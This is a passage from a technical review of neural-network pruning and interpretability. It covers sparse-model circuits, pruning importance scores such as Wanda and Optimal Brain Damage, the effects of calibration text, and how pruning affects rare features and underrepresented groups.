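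In another task, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people. The prompts used for pruning always named a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second person. Many of the pruned circuits used this shortcut and failed on almost all prompts where both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it didn't depend on the shortcut.

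Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One node had positive activations on male names in the full model but negative activations on female names in the circuit. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their mean activation, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori blames the pruning method for these failures and does not take them as evidence against sparse training.

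### What single weights respond to

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided extracting circuits by removing one feed-forward weight at a time from the full model. They found the places in ordinary text where removal changed the predictions most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules for when the weight matters. One such rule was "the token is 'import' or 'from'". They scored each rule as follows:

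recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight active only where the rule applies) ÷ (rise in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

inverse = the same calculation with the weight active only where the rule does not apply

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only elsewhere leaves a rise of 0.00095, the inverse is 0.05. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, so here it is 0.9. A rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to at most half of the text. The last column below shows how many weights had a rule that passed reliably over ten new samples of text.

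| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages all exclude weights of exactly zero. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The most informative comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. It suggests that sparse training makes single weights easier to interpret, although most of the remaining weights still had no reliable rule.

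Some weights may have failed because the rules could only check nearby tokens. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best rule that checked only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could also check up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83.

Like other tests based on average loss, this one could easily miss weights that serve rare features. The researchers treat average effects below 0.000001 as noise, so they would disregard a loss increase of 0.1 that occurred on fewer than 1 token in 100,000.

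### A neuron for verbs of speech

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also analysed a neuron in Drori's sparse model. Its weighted sum averages −2.0 but can reach 3.5 to 3.9 at verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". The lowest values, between −7.2 and −6.4, occur mostly at "is" and "are".

These negative values hardly affect the neuron's output. The GELU activation function leaves 3.5 almost unchanged, but turns −2.0 into about −0.05 and −6.4 into practically zero. Later layers therefore receive a strong signal at speech verbs and a near-zero value both at "is" and at an average token.

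The neuron has 86 nonzero incoming weights. The researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects and sorted them by their rules:

| Number of weights | What they respond to |
|---|---|
| 6 | Speech verbs, which raise the sum |
| 3 | Mainly verbs of thought such as "believed", which lower it |
| 1 | "Would" and "could", which lower it |
| 7 | Commas and full stops |
| 3 | Narrower patterns, such as the word "as" |

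According to the researchers, the neuron's response to "is" and "are" is low largely because of the punctuation weights, since these verbs often come soon after a comma or full stop in the stories. Some of the rules are weak. The one for "would" and "could" had a recovery of only 0.27, well below the threshold. The neuron's output is therefore cleaner than the individual weights that produce it.

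The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure on the sample. So most of this neuron's connections appear to do very little, even in a model trained to have few connections.

### Image features in the most connected neurons

Earlier researchers looked for structure in pruned networks. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, trained a network to sort small photographs into 1,000 classes. Each neuron in the first hidden layer started with 3,072 connections, one for each colour of each pixel. The researchers repeatedly trained the network, removed the smallest 30% of the remaining weights in each layer and reset the others to their values from early in training. After 13 rounds, about 1% of the weights remained, and accuracy had risen from under 9% to over 12%.

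Pruning by size left some neurons in the first layer with far more connections than the roughly 31 each that random pruning would have left. The most connected neurons took input mainly from small patches or lines of nearby pixels, and responded to edges and patches of colour. Neurons near the middle of the ranking by number of connections, with 20 each, had no such clear patterns. Removing the most connected neurons reduced accuracy much faster than removing the least connected ones.

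When Pellegrini and Biroli used only 30% of the training images, the better-connected neurons still took input from pixels close to one another, but the inputs of the less connected ones looked no better than random. They suggest that with less data, random variation in the weights becomes as large as the useful differences between them. Local features also disappeared when they combined the 1,000 classes into ten arbitrary groups, a task that the network had to learn mostly by memorising.

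In these networks, neurons with few surviving connections tended to have no visible feature. But the test detects only features in compact areas of an image, so a neuron that responded to a rare pattern of scattered pixels would also have looked random.

Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, investigated why pruning by weight size produces local features. They made artificial images with the same average brightness and correlations between pairs of pixels as the originals, but without sharp edges. Pruning networks trained on these images in the same way produced no local features.

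With real photographs, the kurtosis of the neurons' weighted sums rose in almost every round of pruning. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a quantity's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are rare but large. A signal that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, but if it is 1 on only 1% of inputs, its kurtosis is 98.

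Random pruning did not produce a significant increase. Pruning by size can therefore make some neurons more specialised, as long as the weights they need are among the large ones.

### Groups with strong links inside and weak links outside

Weak links can also separate whole groups of neurons. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan et al., 2020) tested this in small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. After training, the researchers removed 90% of the weights and used an algorithm to divide each network's neurons into four groups. Neurons in the same layer have no direct links, so a strongly linked group has to extend across several layers.

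The researchers measured the separation of the groups with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = the sum over all groups of (weight of links leaving the group ÷ total link weight of the group's neurons)

Link weights here are absolute values, and a link within a group counts twice in that group's total, once for each neuron it connects. Suppose two groups each have internal links with a total weight of 45, and the links between the groups have a total weight of 10. Each group's total is 2 × 45 + 10 = 100, so the n-cut is 10/100 + 10/100 = 0.2. If the internal links in each group had a total weight of only 25 and the links between the groups had a total weight of 50, the n-cut would be 1.

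They compared each network with 320 copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps the number and sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. They trained ten networks on each dataset with dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, and ten without it. Dividing the n-cut by four gives the average share of a group's link weight that goes to other groups:

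| Images | Dropout | Networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies | Average share leaving a group | Share in shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 10 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| Clothing | No | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
| Clothing | Yes | 10 of 10 | 43% | 50% |
| Ten kinds of object and animal | No | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |
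| Ten kinds of object and animal | Yes | 9 of 10 | 46% | 50% |

Many of the networks were clearly more clusterable than chance, but the differences were small. Even in the most clusterable set, 43% of a group's link weight went to other groups.

Groups form partly because some parts of a task don't need information from each other. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pairs of pictures placed side by side. When the pictures were unrelated and the network had to add their labels, it could process the two halves separately until near the end. These networks were more clusterable, relative to shuffled copies, than networks trained on pairs from the same class.

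Pruning is neither necessary nor sufficient for clusterability. Six large unpruned image classifiers were each more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. In small convolutional networks, pruning did not increase clusterability relative to shuffled copies.

A network may also have a low n-cut without having useful groups of neurons. Some networks trained with an L2 penalty had n-cuts close to zero because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained these networks because their n-cuts gave little information about how the other neurons were organised.

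A well-separated group may still have no distinct function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared groups found by this kind of algorithm with random groups of the same size in the same layer. The algorithm's groups were more likely than the random ones to be important for accuracy, but were not always more important on average. Neurons within each of its groups tended to respond to similar visual features, though not to the same classes.

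### What carries over to dense models

Some mechanisms found in sparse models seem to exist in dense ones. One circuit that Gao and colleagues found estimates how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

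They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using linear maps to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. The dense model therefore represents the same feature, but the translated change can involve many numbers in its residual stream, so the feature does not necessarily have its own neuron, let alone one with few connections.

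Networks with many connections can also have small circuits and specialised neurons. Arora and colleagues found that in ordinary dense models, circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports neurons with mostly single meanings in a model that limits how many neurons are active at once, rather than how many weights they have. OpenAI's models also limited activations, keeping about a quarter of them, so weight sparsity may not be the only reason they are easier to interpret.

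These results don't show that weakly connected neurons in dense models are specialised. Neurons in the sparse models have few connections because the training procedure enforced this by repeatedly removing the smallest weights. Dense training has no similar pressure for a neuron with small weights to have a single meaning. Developers also can't safely make a dense neuron sparse by deleting its small weights, because thousands of them may add up to a strong connection, as they do in neuron E.

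## How pruning methods score a rarely used neuron

Most pruning methods follow the same procedure:

1. Give every weight or neuron an importance score, which *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) defines as a number showing how much the network would degrade without it.
2. Rank the weights or neurons by score.
3. Remove the lowest-ranked ones until the network is small enough.
4. Optionally, retrain what remains and start again.

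The most direct way to score a neuron is to switch it off and measure how much the network's error changes. Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) did this for each neuron in turn in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, measuring error on a validation set. This takes one pass through the data per neuron, which was feasible for their networks of 100 neurons. A model with 524,288 hidden neurons, such as Rnj-1, would need more than half a million passes, so practical methods estimate the change in error from quantities that take little computation.

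Even exact scores go out of date during pruning, because each removal changes how much the other neurons matter. When Sharma and colleagues removed neurons in the order of a single ranking, the error began to rise immediately. They report that recomputing the ranking after every removal let them remove 40% to 70% of neurons with little effect and no retraining.

Retraining can repair a lot of the damage from pruning. *Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016) removed neurons from several layers of VGG-16, an early image classifier, in one step. Before pruning, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses for 88.4% of photographs. This fell to 46.7% after pruning, then rose to 89.6% with retraining. Retraining a large language model after pruning is usually too expensive, so developers rely on scores computed from a small sample called calibration data. Even if they did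 retrain the model, this could restore a rare feature only if the training data contained it.

### Single weights and whole neurons

Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for pruning whole neurons. Removing a neuron also removes all its incoming and outgoing weights, and a network has far fewer neurons than weights to rank. Dixit and colleagues found a clear correlation between the size of a neuron's weights and its contribution in networks trained with weight penalties, so Sharma and colleagues' claim that the two are unrelated is too strong.

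Neuron pruning either keeps a rarely used neuron intact or deletes it. Weight pruning can also damage it gradually. Losing some incoming weights may change what the neuron responds to, and losing some outgoing weights reduces what it passes on. Losing all its outgoing weights has the same effect as deleting it.

### Magnitude and curvature

The simplest score for a weight w is its magnitude:

magnitude score = |w|

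To prune 60% of the weights by magnitude, a developer sets the 60% with the smallest absolute values to zero. Alvarez (2024) reasons in *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* that a larger weight can represent a stronger connection, so the smallest weights should contribute least to the network's predictions. Scoring a weight by its absolute value requires no data, so a neuron is not penalised for firing rarely, but this score also ignores the size of the activations that the weight multiplies. According to *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, magnitude rules often remove the wrong weights, because small weights can be necessary for low error.

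Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed estimating the rise in the loss instead:

Optimal Brain Damage score = h × w² / 2

Here h is the curvature, or second derivative, of the loss with respect to the weight. At the end of training the loss should be near a minimum, where its slope is zero. Changing a weight by a small amount d then raises the loss by about hd²/2. Removing the weight changes it by its full size, w, so the estimated increase is hw²/2. This estimate assumes that training has converged, that the loss is close to quadratic, and that the effects of removing several weights add up.

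The researchers tested the score on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights by this score raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise for about the first 800 deletions, after which the assumptions began to fail.

The curvature for an outgoing weight contains the square of the neuron's activation, averaged over the training data. Inputs on which a ReLU neuron outputs zero add nothing to this average, so if the neuron fires half as often and nothing else changes, its score halves.

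A later method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, drops the assumption that the effects of removing individual weights add up. Gupta and Agrawal give its score as w² / (2[H⁻¹]), where H is the matrix of all second derivatives and [H⁻¹] is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of H. Suppose two neurons feed one linear output, the mean square of each activation is 1, and the mean product of the two is 0.9. With squared error, the Optimal Brain Surgeon score is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 times the Optimal Brain Damage score. It is lower because the method also adjusts the remaining weight, which can compensate for most of the removed neuron's contribution. SparseGPT, a common method for language models, applies the same idea one layer at a time.

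### Wanda

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which multiplies a weight's magnitude by the size of its input:

Wanda score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here x lists the weight's input values across all the calibration tokens, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Magnitude pruning works badly on large language models partly because a few internal features have values about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight applied to one of them can matter a great deal. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B reduced average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning.

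Wanda compares weights only within an output row (the weights that feed the same output) and removes the same share from every row. A hidden neuron's incoming weights form one row, so it loses the same share of them however rarely it fires. Its outgoing weights are compared with those of other neurons, and their scores depend on the neuron's own activations, so firing rarely makes them more likely to be removed.

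Wanda may still prune the incoming weights of a rarely used neuron, because their scores depend on the size of each input over all calibration tokens, including the many on which the neuron is inactive. If a neuron responds to a surname through an input that is large only at that surname, the input's norm may be small, and Wanda may remove the weight that the neuron most depends on.

### Why Wanda and Optimal Brain Damage agree in a linear layer

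For a single linear layer, Wanda and Optimal Brain Damage rank weights in the same order within a row. Take one output, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and let the error over N calibration tokens be half the average squared difference between y and its target t:

E = (1/2N) × Σ(y − t)²

The sum runs over tokens. Differentiating twice with respect to one weight w, whose input is x, gives the curvature:

h = (1/N) × Σx² = ‖x‖²/N

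Putting this into the Optimal Brain Damage formula gives

hw²/2 = w²‖x‖²/(2N) = (Wanda score)²/(2N)

Squaring the scores and dividing them all by the same number does not change their order. If the target is the layer's output before pruning, the formula gives the exact error from removing one weight, because removing it changes the output by wx on each token.

The Optimal Brain Damage and Wanda scores can differ in a full network. Optimal Brain Damage uses the curvature of the network's final loss, which reflects how sensitive later layers are to a change, whereas Wanda measures only how much the layer's own output changes.

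### Firing-rate and mean-activation rules

Other rules score whole neurons by how active they are. Hu and colleagues measured the average percentage of zeros in each neuron's output over 50,000 images. They reasoned that a neuron whose output is mostly zero contributes very little to later layers. In each layer they trimmed, they removed neurons whose percentage of zeros was more than one standard deviation above the layer's average.

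A mean-activation rule scores a neuron by the average size of its activation, as the dormancy score does, instead of counting zeros. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) uses a version of this rule for models that need to perform only one task. It compares a neuron's mean activation on prompts for that task with its mean activation on other prompts, and treats neurons that are more active on the other prompts as candidates for removal. None of these rules uses the neuron's outgoing weights.

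### Scores for the three example neurons

Suppose the example neurons A, B and C feed the same output and the calibration text has one million tokens. A fires on 500,000 of them with an activation of 1, so its outgoing weight of 0.5 has a Wanda score of √500,000 × 0.5 ≈ 354. B fires on only 100 tokens but with an activation of 4, so its outgoing weight of 2 has a score of √(100 × 4²) × 2 = 80. C also fires on 100 tokens, with an activation of 1, so its outgoing weight of 0.01 has a score of √100 × 0.01 = 0.1.

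| Score | A | B | C | Order of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.5 | 2 | 0.01 | B, A, C |
| Wanda | 354 | 80 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| Optimal Brain Damage, for one linear layer | 0.0625 | 0.0032 | 0.000000005 | A, B, C |
| Mean activation | 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | A, B, C |
| Firing rate | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | A, then B and C equal |

C, the weakly connected neuron, comes last under every rule, although it ties with B on firing rate. The rules rank B, the rare neuron with strong weights, differently. If only one neuron can stay, magnitude pruning keeps B and the other rules keep A.

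Magnitude pruning drops C only because of how its weights happen to be scaled. The rescaling described earlier raises C's outgoing weight to 2, so C ties with B and ranks above A on magnitude, but its Wanda score is still 0.1.

Wanda penalises rare firing less than a simple average does. B's average contribution is about 1/300 of A's, but its Wanda score is almost a quarter of A's, because Wanda squares activations, which gives extra weight to large, occasional ones. B would have a higher Wanda score than A if it fired on more than 1 token in 512, but it would have to fire on more than 1 in 32 for its average contribution to exceed A's.

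Some methods replace a removed neuron with its mean activation. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, FLAP, in *What We Keep of What We Forget*. It adds a constant to the layer's output equal to the removed neurons' average contribution. This hardly makes up for removing B, which contributes 0.0008 on average but 8 on the tokens where it fires.

### What the calibration text leaves out

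A neuron whose trigger never appears in the calibration text has a Wanda score of |w| × 0 = 0, however large w is. It would rank below C, which scores 0.01 if it fires even once. The activity rules also give the untriggered neuron a score of zero, as does Optimal Brain Damage if the data used to calculate the curvature lacks the trigger. With GELU or SiLU, the scores would be small instead of exactly zero.

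Calibration texts are often short enough for this to happen. A common choice is 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens. If firings are independent, B would fire about 26 times on a text of that length. A neuron that fires on 1 token in 100,000 has a 7% chance of never firing on it, and one that fires on 1 in 10 million has a 97% chance.

Neurons' scores depend on the source of the text as well as its length. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) noted that the leading methods all took their samples from C4, a large collection of web pages. Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, ranked the feed-forward neurons in each layer by importance and then repeated the ranking with different text. A new sample from the same source gave nearly the same ranking, with a median correlation of 0.98. Switching between Wikipedia articles and Wall Street Journal news reduced the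 correlation to 0.62, with some neurons moving a long way in the ranking and others hardly moving.

Differences between subjects are larger still among the highest-scoring neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied six mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few experts process each token. Their score extends Wanda's to whole neurons:

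score = √(Σ(p × a)²) × ‖v‖

Here a is the neuron's activation, v is the vector of its outgoing weights, and p is the weight the model gives the neuron's expert on that token, or zero if the expert is not in use. The researchers scored neurons on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and took the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%. A neuron outside the top 6.25% might survive moderate pruning, so these figures overstate how many neurons a change of text would remove.

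Ali and colleagues directly measured which parts of a network pruning removes, though they studied whole experts instead of neurons. Changing the domain of the calibration text altered the set of removed experts 4 to 9 times as much as drawing a new sample of general text of the same length.

### Which abilities survive

The choice of calibration text also affects what the pruned model can do. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights from Qwen2.5-7B using different calibration texts. The table gives the pruned model's scores as percentages of the original model's. Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so its scores differ between texts only because different weights survive.

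| Method and calibration text | General language and facts | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, no text | 2.2 | 54.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Wanda, C4 | 63.9 | 89.6 | 8.7 | 28.2 |
| Wanda, MetaMath (mathematics problems) | 54.8 | 89.3 | 34.5 | 52.9 |
| Wanda, mixture with extra code | 62.7 | 88.4 | 47.4 | 37.9 |
| Wanda, equal mixture of four kinds of text | 63.4 | 88.9 | 46.1 | 47.7 |

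Common-sense scores differ by about one point between calibration texts, but code scores differ more than fivefold, so a developer who tested only common sense would conclude that the choice of text hardly matters. The pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B was much weaker overall, but it kept 14.7% of the original model's code score when calibrated on the equal mixture, compared with 1.3% when calibrated on C4.

Magnitude pruning was by far the worst method, so ignoring the calibration text does not solve the problem. It keeps B in the three-neuron example, but this helps little if the same rule removes many small weights that multiply large activations.

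The language of the calibration text has a similar effect. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, removed half the weights of Llama-3 8B with Wanda. Perplexity on Arabic text was 39.1 after calibration on English and 26.3 after calibration on Arabic. On Swahili text, it was 35.5 after calibration on English and 24.0 after calibration on Swahili. Lower perplexity did not reliably mean better results on other tasks. Calibrating in the language of the test gave the best result in only 8 of 25 comparisons using Wanda. The researchers also report that pruning has difficulty keeping language-specific neurons that rarely fire.

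Some results suggest that pruning can be less sensitive to the choice of text. *GRASPrune* (2026) learns which structures to keep instead of calculating a fixed score. The average accuracy of a pruned LLaMA-2-7B ranged only from 59.4% to 62.1% when the text used for pruning came from Wikipedia, news or C4. But all three sources are general English text, and the method may have kept different neurons even though average accuracy was similar.

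More calibration text does not consistently improve the results either, according to *NIRVANA* (2025) and, for pruning whole experts, *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026). A small sample may be enough to rank the neurons that matter for ordinary benchmarks. But these results are weak evidence about rare neurons, because a benchmark that seldom contains their triggers would not reveal their loss.

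### Making scores less dependent on the text

Combining text sources can help, as Xu and colleagues' equal mixture did, but not always. In GPrune-LLM, Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's scores on Wikipedia and news text when pruning half of LLaMA2-7B. The resulting model predicted news text better than one pruned using Wikipedia alone, but its average accuracy on seven tasks was lower, at 42.2% instead of 45.7%.

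GPrune-LLM instead divides neurons into groups with similar weights and similar changes in rank between texts, then compares neurons within each group. With the same two sources, accuracy rose to 47.2%. But it kept fewer neurons than FLAP in the groups with the least stable ranks (34.9% compared with 43.7%). A specialised neuron's rank depends on whether its trigger is in the text, so a method that works better on average may remove more specialised neurons.

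The pruning method that Zhou and colleagues built on their expert-based score takes the opposite approach. One version puts the scores from each domain on a common scale before choosing which neurons to keep, so neurons important to a single domain are more likely to survive. This protects only the domains the developer included, and a neuron whose trigger appears in none of them still scores close to zero.

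## What happens to rare features when a model is pruned

Pruning methods that score neurons by activity are likely to remove rarely used ones, but a low score doesn't show what the pruned model will lose. Among studies that compare the features inside a model before and after pruning, one found that rare features survive best. Many researchers who tested pruned models on rare inputs found that performance drops most on those inputs.

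### Matching features across two models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, pruned three small language models: Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They removed up to 60% of the weights, either by magnitude or with Wanda, and did not retrain the models. They then trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at a middle layer of each original and pruned model. These SAEs keep only the 64 strongest features on each token.

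Each SAE feature has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the SAE's reconstruction when active. The researchers compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature of the original model counted as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

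The researchers sorted the original model's features into fifths by firing rate. The table shows how many features in the rarest and most frequent fifths survived pruning, and the model's perplexity before and after.

| Model and pruning method | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64.2 | 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
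| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 50% | 64.2 | over 1 million | 22.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 64.2 | 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 64.2 | 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude, 30% | 410 | 2,359 | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 410 | 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 | 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
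| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 | 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent. Five groups in random order would form a perfect ranking, in either direction, 2 times in 120. However, the 17 conditions are not independent, because they come from only three models.

Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is likely to disturb frequent features because they rely on weights that many features share, while rare features rely on more specific weights. They advise developers to check the firing rates of any features that matter for safety, because rare ones are much more likely to survive pruning.

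The features called "rare" in this study are only moderately rare. With 64 of 9,216 features active on each token, the average Gemma 3 feature fires on 1 token in 144. The researchers trained the SAEs on 1.5 million tokens and measured firing rates on another 300,000, so a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would probably not appear in the study.

### Features that may match because they hardly moved

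Borobia and colleagues found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points. Between the original and lightly pruned models, 50% to 80% matched. The researchers conclude from this gap that their results reflect real effects of pruning and not the randomness of SAE training.

However, the two figures come from different kinds of comparison. According to the paper, all comparisons between original and pruned models use seed 0 (the seed fixes the random starting weights). Both SAEs apparently started from identical weights, in which case all their features matched before training began.

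A shared start could favour rare features in particular. If an SAE reconstructs the activation vector x as x̂, the gradient of its squared error for one feature's decoder direction is

2z × (x̂ − x)

where z is the feature's activation. A feature that is inactive on a token has z = 0, so its direction gets no gradient from that token. In a batch of 2,048 tokens, the average Gemma 3 feature fires about 14 times, while a feature that fires a hundredth as often is absent from about six batches in seven. Rare features may therefore stay closer to their starting directions in both SAEs.

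The threshold of 0.7 leaves plenty of room for this. Suppose a direction starts with length 1, and training adds a vector of length m to it in each SAE. If the two added vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the starting direction, the similarity between the final directions is

1 / (1 + m²)

This stays above 0.7 until m reaches about 0.65, so training could move the direction in each SAE by almost two-thirds of its length, towards unrelated targets, and the feature would still count as surviving.

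This explanation is an inference that the study did not test. How far the rare features moved depends on the optimiser and on the training program's regular resets of dead features. Researchers could check it by comparing each trained feature with its starting direction. They could also train two SAEs with the same seed on the unpruned model's activations for different text, which would give a fairer baseline than SAEs with different seeds.

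The results for badly damaged models make the inference more plausible. After Wanda removed half of Gemma 3's weights, the model could barely predict text, yet 65.2% of its rarest features counted as surviving. It seems unlikely that most of the model's specialised knowledge remained intact, but directions that had hardly moved would produce this result. The best evidence against this explanation is Llama after 30% pruning with Wanda, because the model still worked well and its rare features also survived better. But the gap was much smaller in that case, and a shared start could also have contributed to it.

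The two pruning methods also rank differently by feature matching than by model quality. At 30% pruning, Gemma 3 kept 66.9% of its features with Wanda and 52.1% with magnitude pruning, but its perplexity was much worse with Wanda. The paper's statement that Wanda consistently gave better perplexity is wrong for Gemma 3 at 20% to 40% pruning.

### Rare SAE features that represent nothing

SAE training can also create rare features that have no meaning. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of preliminary research notes, describes an "ultralow density cluster" that contained most of the features in very wide SAEs. These features fired very rarely and had no obvious interpretation, and their decoder directions looked like random vectors. The suggested explanation is that the L1 penalty on activations suppressed the features before training gave them a useful direction.

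When comparing SAEs with the same seed, one could easily mistake ultralow-density features for rare features that survived pruning. Borobia and colleagues report that every feature in their Gemma 3 SAEs was alive, but this doesn't rule out the mistake, because ultralow-density features also fire occasionally.

Borobia and colleagues' TopK SAEs had no L1 penalty, but TopK training can also fail to find features. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod generated artificial data from 1,024 known features, with 16 active in each example. When these features pointed in similar directions, more than 95% of the TopK SAEs' features were dead at typical settings. Rarity can't explain this, because each feature in the data occurred in about 1 example in 64. Resetting dead features, as Borobia and colleagues did, makes them fire again but does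 not guarantee that they will represent anything meaningful.

A rare SAE feature is more credible if it reappears when training starts from another seed. Many are doubtful by that standard. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the rarer features of their transcoders, which matched no single neuron, were much less reproducible than the others.

### Nearly equal effects from removal

Removing a feature gives more direct evidence of whether the model uses it. Borobia and colleagues selected the 100 features with the best matches after pruning and the 100 with the worst. They removed one feature at a time and used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how much the model's next-token predictions changed.

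| Model before pruning | Average effect of the best-matched features | Average effect of the worst-matched features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.497 | 0.498 |

The researchers conclude that survival does not predict how much a model relies on a feature. That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Many of the best-matched features are presumably rare, so they would not fire in some of the 64 test passages, and removing them there would change nothing. Their average effect should therefore be clearly smaller than that of frequent features.

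The SAE's reconstruction error probably explains why the figures are so similar. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, then compared the predictions with the original ones. The reconstruction misses 36.7% of the variance in Gemma 3's activations. If the original predictions came from the model running without the SAE, every measurement includes the effect of this error, which is the same whichever feature the researchers remove. Comparing against predictions from the full reconstruction would isolate the feature's effect.

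### Uneven harm to small groups

The first evidence that pruning harms performance on rare inputs came from image classifiers. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, reported that good overall accuracy after compression can hide very high error rates on a small subset of examples. They also found that pruning disproportionately harms performance on underrepresented features.

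Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, looked for the cause. They trained an image classifier to sort face photographs into five ethnic groups, then removed the smallest weights. Accuracy on the largest group, with 42% of the photographs, barely changed, and it rose after heavy pruning. Accuracy on the smallest group, labelled "Others", with 7% of the photographs, was already much lower before pruning and fell sharply afterwards.

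Their analysis puts an upper limit on how much a group's loss can rise. Leaving out smaller terms, the limit is

‖g‖ × d + ½ × h × d²

Here g is the gradient of the loss on that group alone, d is the distance that pruning moves the network's weights, and h is the largest curvature of the group's loss.

Small groups tend to have larger gradients. At the end of training, the gradient averaged over all the data is close to zero, but the gradients for separate groups need not be. Suppose 90% of the examples belong to group 1 and 10% to group 2. The average is zero when

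0.9g₁ + 0.1g₂ = 0

so the gradient for group 2 is nine times as long as the one for group 1. Removing weights can then raise the loss on group 2 much more.

The curvature h tends to be higher when the classifier is unsure. With two classes, part of the limit on h is proportional to f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability of one class. That product is 0.25 when f is 50% but only about 0.01 when f is 99%.

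An upper limit shows only that a small group can lose more. The smallest group in the experiment was also harder to classify from the start, so the results don't separate rarity from difficulty. The explanation also doesn't require any neuron to specialise in the small group. Pruning can harm rare inputs by changing weights that all inputs share, so uneven harm is not evidence that a network has lost specialised neurons.

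### Rare facts in language models

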